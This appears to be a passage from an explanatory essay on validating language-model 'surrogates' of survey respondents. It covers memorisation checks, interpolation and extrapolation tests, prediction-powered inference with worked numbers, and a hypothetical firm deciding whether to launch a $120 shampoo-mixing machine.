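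worth = V / G

Here V measures how much individual answers vary, and G is the model's average squared error, both summed over the answer options. If people split 60–40 on a question and the model is off by 10 percentage points, V is 0.48 and G is 0.02, so the model is worth V/G = 24 people. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on each of six other survey programmes. The small number of questions may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make memorisation likely.

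The best of these checks uses only results from after the training cut-off, as Vivalt did with economic trials. Passing it shows only that the model did not recall the results, and even that is uncertain if they leaked early or the company has since updated the model. To avoid silent updates, Ludwig and colleagues recommend using models whose parameters anyone can download and testing them on documents published after the parameters were. Confidential records that were never public can also be used for testing. The drawback of using only open models is that, as Hullman and colleagues note, the largest proprietary models have tended to match people best.

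### Interpolation: new cases of a familiar kind

To test interpolation, a researcher defines a collection of settings, draws some at random, hides the human answers from the surrogate and then compares the two sets of answers. As with Manning and Horton's games, the random draw makes the score a fair estimate of the surrogate's average score across the whole collection, but not for settings outside it. The estimate is fair even if the model has memorised part of the collection, because memorised cases will be about as common in the sample as in the collection.

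Researchers must test a surrogate by hiding the kind of answers it will later have to predict. Kim and Lee's model was much better at filling in individual missing answers than at predicting responses to questions nobody had answered. A company that wants answers to new questions should therefore hide whole questions, because a test on scattered missing answers would overstate the surrogate's accuracy.

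The score also needs to be compared with a baseline. For the digital twins built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, a suitable baseline is a model given only each person's demographic details. According to Hou and Wang, the latest version of that study reports 60.4% accuracy on General Social Survey questions with demographic details alone and 72.8% with the interviews and other survey answers. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so the extra information closed about two-thirds of the gap between the demographic model and people's own consistency.

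Passing a test justifies using a surrogate only for the quantity tested and within the range of settings sampled. A surrogate that ranks advertisements correctly can help a researcher choose which to try, but it may not predict how large their effects will be, which the researcher needs to know to plan the size of an experiment. Realistic answers don't guarantee realistic treatment effects either, as Li and Ji found.

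The pass also applies to average accuracy, and errors on individual questions can be much larger. For the best model that Bang and colleagues tested on older surveys, the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the total squared error. A company asking hundreds of minor questions may be able to tolerate that, but a company whose future depends on one question can't tell whether that question is in the worst tenth.

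### Extrapolation: increasing the distance

To test extrapolation, a researcher has to decide how future cases will differ from the existing data, then test the surrogate on cases that differ more and more in that way. For example, a streaming service might have data on how customers respond to monthly prices from $8 to $12. It would choose its prompts using only those data, then ask both people and the surrogate about prices of $14, $17 and $20. The surrogate's errors might be 2, 3 and 14 percentage points, respectively.

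If the company can accept errors of about 3 points, the test justifies using the surrogate for prices up to $17. It doesn't justify predictions at $25, or at $14 in another country. Even if the surrogate passed a separate test in the other country at the old prices, that wouldn't justify using it for a new price there, since customers in that country may be more sensitive to price. The company would have to test both changes together.

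Trusting a model up to the distance from its training data at which it was tested is a sensible working rule, but not a guarantee. Demand might drop sharply at $15 because a rival charges that much, and a test at $14 and $17 could miss the reason. Testing several cases at each distance reduces this risk.

The most common problem with extrapolation tests is that the new cases are too similar to the known ones. A researcher can check for this by copying the human answer from the nearest known case and measuring its accuracy. If customers respond to $14 almost exactly as they did to $12, copying will do as well as the surrogate, and the test gives little evidence that the surrogate can extrapolate. The researcher may also measure the distance between cases by the wrong feature, like the café chain that didn't know whether its customers responded to price in dollars or as a share of income.

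Researchers have rarely run such demanding tests. Hullman and colleagues cite a review by Anthis and colleagues, which found that only one of 53 studies compared a model's predictions for novel scenarios with people's predictions of the same results. That study was an early version of the work by Ashokkumar and colleagues. Such comparisons show whether the results are hard for people to predict too, or whether a person could easily have avoided the model's errors.

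### Two ways to justify using simulated answers

In the most common approach, which Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers match in one setting, then treat them as interchangeable in a related one. The answers might match in their average or in the direction of an effect, or people might be unable to tell them apart. This procedure doesn't measure the model's error in the new setting.

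A low error rate in the first setting isn't enough, because the errors can be related to what a researcher wants to study. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's yes-or-no labels matched people's 90% of the time. An analysis that used those labels in place of people's was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The alternative to heuristic validation is statistical calibration, in which researchers collect some human answers in the setting they care about and use them to correct the simulated ones. Hullman and colleagues accept heuristic validation for exploring ideas, but argue that research meant to confirm a hypothesis needs calibration. The distinction is sound because only calibration measures how wrong the model is in the target setting.

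### Correcting a simulation with human answers

The simplest form of calibration is prediction-powered inference. Let Y be a person's answer and f(X) the model's prediction from a description X of that person. However bad the model is, it is always true that

average of Y = average of f(X) + average of [Y − f(X)]

The first average on the right needs only the model, so researchers can estimate it from as many simulated answers as they like. The second is the correction for the model's average error, which they can estimate from a small sample of people. With N simulated answers and n people who have also answered, the estimate is

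(1/N) × Σ f(Xⱼ) + (1/n) × Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)]

For example, a model answers a yes-or-no question as 10,000 members of a population, and the simulated mean is 0.62. The researchers then ask 200 real people, drawn at random from the same population, and have the model predict each one's answer. The people average 0.55 and the model's predictions for them average 0.63. The model is 0.08 too high, so the corrected estimate is

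0.62 + (0.55 − 0.63) = 0.54

Writing the same calculation as 0.55 − (0.63 − 0.62) = 0.54 makes the model's contribution clearer. The people's own average was 0.55. The model predicted slightly more agreement among these 200 people than in the whole population, so the method lowers their average by 0.01. If every prediction had been 0.10 higher, the result would still be 0.54. The model can be badly biased and still be useful, as long as its predictions tend to be higher for people who are more likely to agree.

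Whether the corrected estimate is more precise depends on how closely the model's answers match individual people's. When N is much larger than n, the correction changes the variance of the estimate from Var(Y)/n to about Var(Y − f)/n. In the example, 200 people alone give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points. If the model gives yes-or-no answers that have a correlation of 0.3 with people's, the correction increases the margin to 8.1 points, so the researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. Hou and Wang report a comparison in which this form of the method lost precision.

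The remedy is to apply only part of the adjustment:

0.55 − λ × (0.63 − 0.62)

The researchers choose the weight λ that makes the variance as small as possible. Here it is about 0.3, which gives an estimate of 0.547 and a margin of 6.6 points. With the best weight and many simulated answers, the estimate is as precise as one from

n / (1 − r²)

people, where r is the correlation between predictions and answers. For 200 people and a correlation of 0.3, that is about 220 people. The 10,000 simulated answers have added the equivalent of 20 interviews.

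Gains in practice have been about this size. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the method on 83 questions about opinions and health. Conventional algorithms trained on survey data added the equivalent of 7–12% more respondents, and language models added less. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined estimate was at most as precise as one based on 11,275 human decisions alone.

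In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka study randomised trials in which the researcher has a prediction for every participant but a measured outcome for only some. They derive estimates of the average treatment effect that are unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

All these methods need people from the target setting. The 200 people have to come from the population that the 10,000 simulated respondents represent and answer the same question under the same conditions. Users then don't need to extrapolate, because they can measure the model's error in that setting from the human answers. Wei and Zhu state that the method doesn't justify extrapolating to a different population.

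Measuring the error in one setting and subtracting it in another assumes that the error stays the same, which is itself an extrapolation. In the Upworthy data, phrasing a headline as a question reduced clicks, and GPT-4o-mini's predictions recovered only 39% of that effect. Halving those predictions, a correction that worked for GPT-4 in survey experiments, would have made them worse.

A corrected average doesn't guarantee correct figures for subgroups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites a study in which correcting the estimate for a whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%. Anyone who needs separate figures for women has to check the correction on women.

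### A firm with a new kind of product

Consider a firm that sells shampoo and is thinking of launching a $120 bathroom machine that mixes shampoo to order from refillable cartridges. No such machine is on the market. The firm has a surrogate that predicts 40% of its customers would buy one, and the following evidence about the surrogate's accuracy:

| Evidence | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The model correctly states last year's sales of leading shampoos | Looking up similar market facts |
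| The surrogate ranked a random sample of ordinary shampoos much as people did | Ranking other ordinary shampoos |
| It did equally well on shampoos launched after its training cut-off | The same use, with recall of the results ruled out |
| With prompts chosen using liquid shampoos, it predicted interest in solid bars | Predictions for similar changes of form at similar prices |
| Repeated runs and three other models also predict about 40% | No conclusion about accuracy |

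None of this evidence covers a machine that costs many times as much as a bottle, takes up space and commits its owner to buying cartridges. The test with solid bars comes closest, but it changed only the form of the shampoo.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it may look. When the best model that Bang and colleagues tested missed by more than five points, the second-best model erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

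A firm also needs to know whether its error comes from the mix of simulated people or from the answers they give. Tigre and Souto discuss a company that forecasts demand for a new household product using a simulated panel with too many young city dwellers. Giving those respondents less weight corrects the mix. But if the model also exaggerates how much young city dwellers want the product, reweighting won't fix that, and only answers from real customers can reveal it. Tigre and Souto also cite a study of a laptop with a built-in projector, in which GPT-3.5 overestimated what people would pay for the projector by a factor of about three. GPT-4o's estimates were close to people's, but the researchers needed human answers to know that.

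The firm should treat the 40% as a guess, but it can still use the surrogate to find confusing wording, collect possible objections and decide which versions of the machine to show people. Anthis and colleagues support this kind of use because finding interesting possibilities can matter more in a pilot study than avoiding false leads.

The most useful small study would offer people the machine at a real price. The firm could recruit 400 people at random from its target market, show each a working prototype, offer it at either $90 or $150, and ask for a refundable deposit. A deposit is better evidence than a stated intention, and assigning the prices at random shows how much price matters. If 10% of the 200 people offered the lower price leave a deposit, the margin of error is about 4 points. That would settle the question for a firm that needs 20% to break even, but a firm that needs 9%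 should recruit more people.

Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of such a study to minimise the sum of its cost and the expected cost of a wrong decision. If each participant costs $50, recruiting 200 more costs $10,000. When a failed launch would cost $2 million, the extra participants are worth recruiting if they reduce the chance of failure by more than half a percentage point. A larger study is easier to justify when the product is less like anything the firm has tested before.

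The surrogate can add a little to this study. Nobody knows whether it can predict demand for the machine as well as current models predict answers to ordinary poll questions, but even then its predictions would be only as informative as answers from about 50 people, at most. It may be more useful for minor questions that the firm had no room to ask. In weekly American polls, Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the real results of three other questions from the same survey, which raised the value of its predictions from the equivalent of 31 people's answers to 38.5. Combining its predictions with those of twelve other models added the equivalent of only 1.5 people. The firm should therefore spend its money on human answers to the few questions that decide the launch, then hide some of those answers from the surrogate and check whether it can predict them from the rest.

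Even this study involves some extrapolation, because people who have seen a prototype for ten minutes may behave differently after months of buying cartridges. A trial sale in one town would come closer to the setting the firm cares about. It would also provide the first records of how people use such a machine, and the firm could test the surrogate against them before asking it about the next version of the machine.
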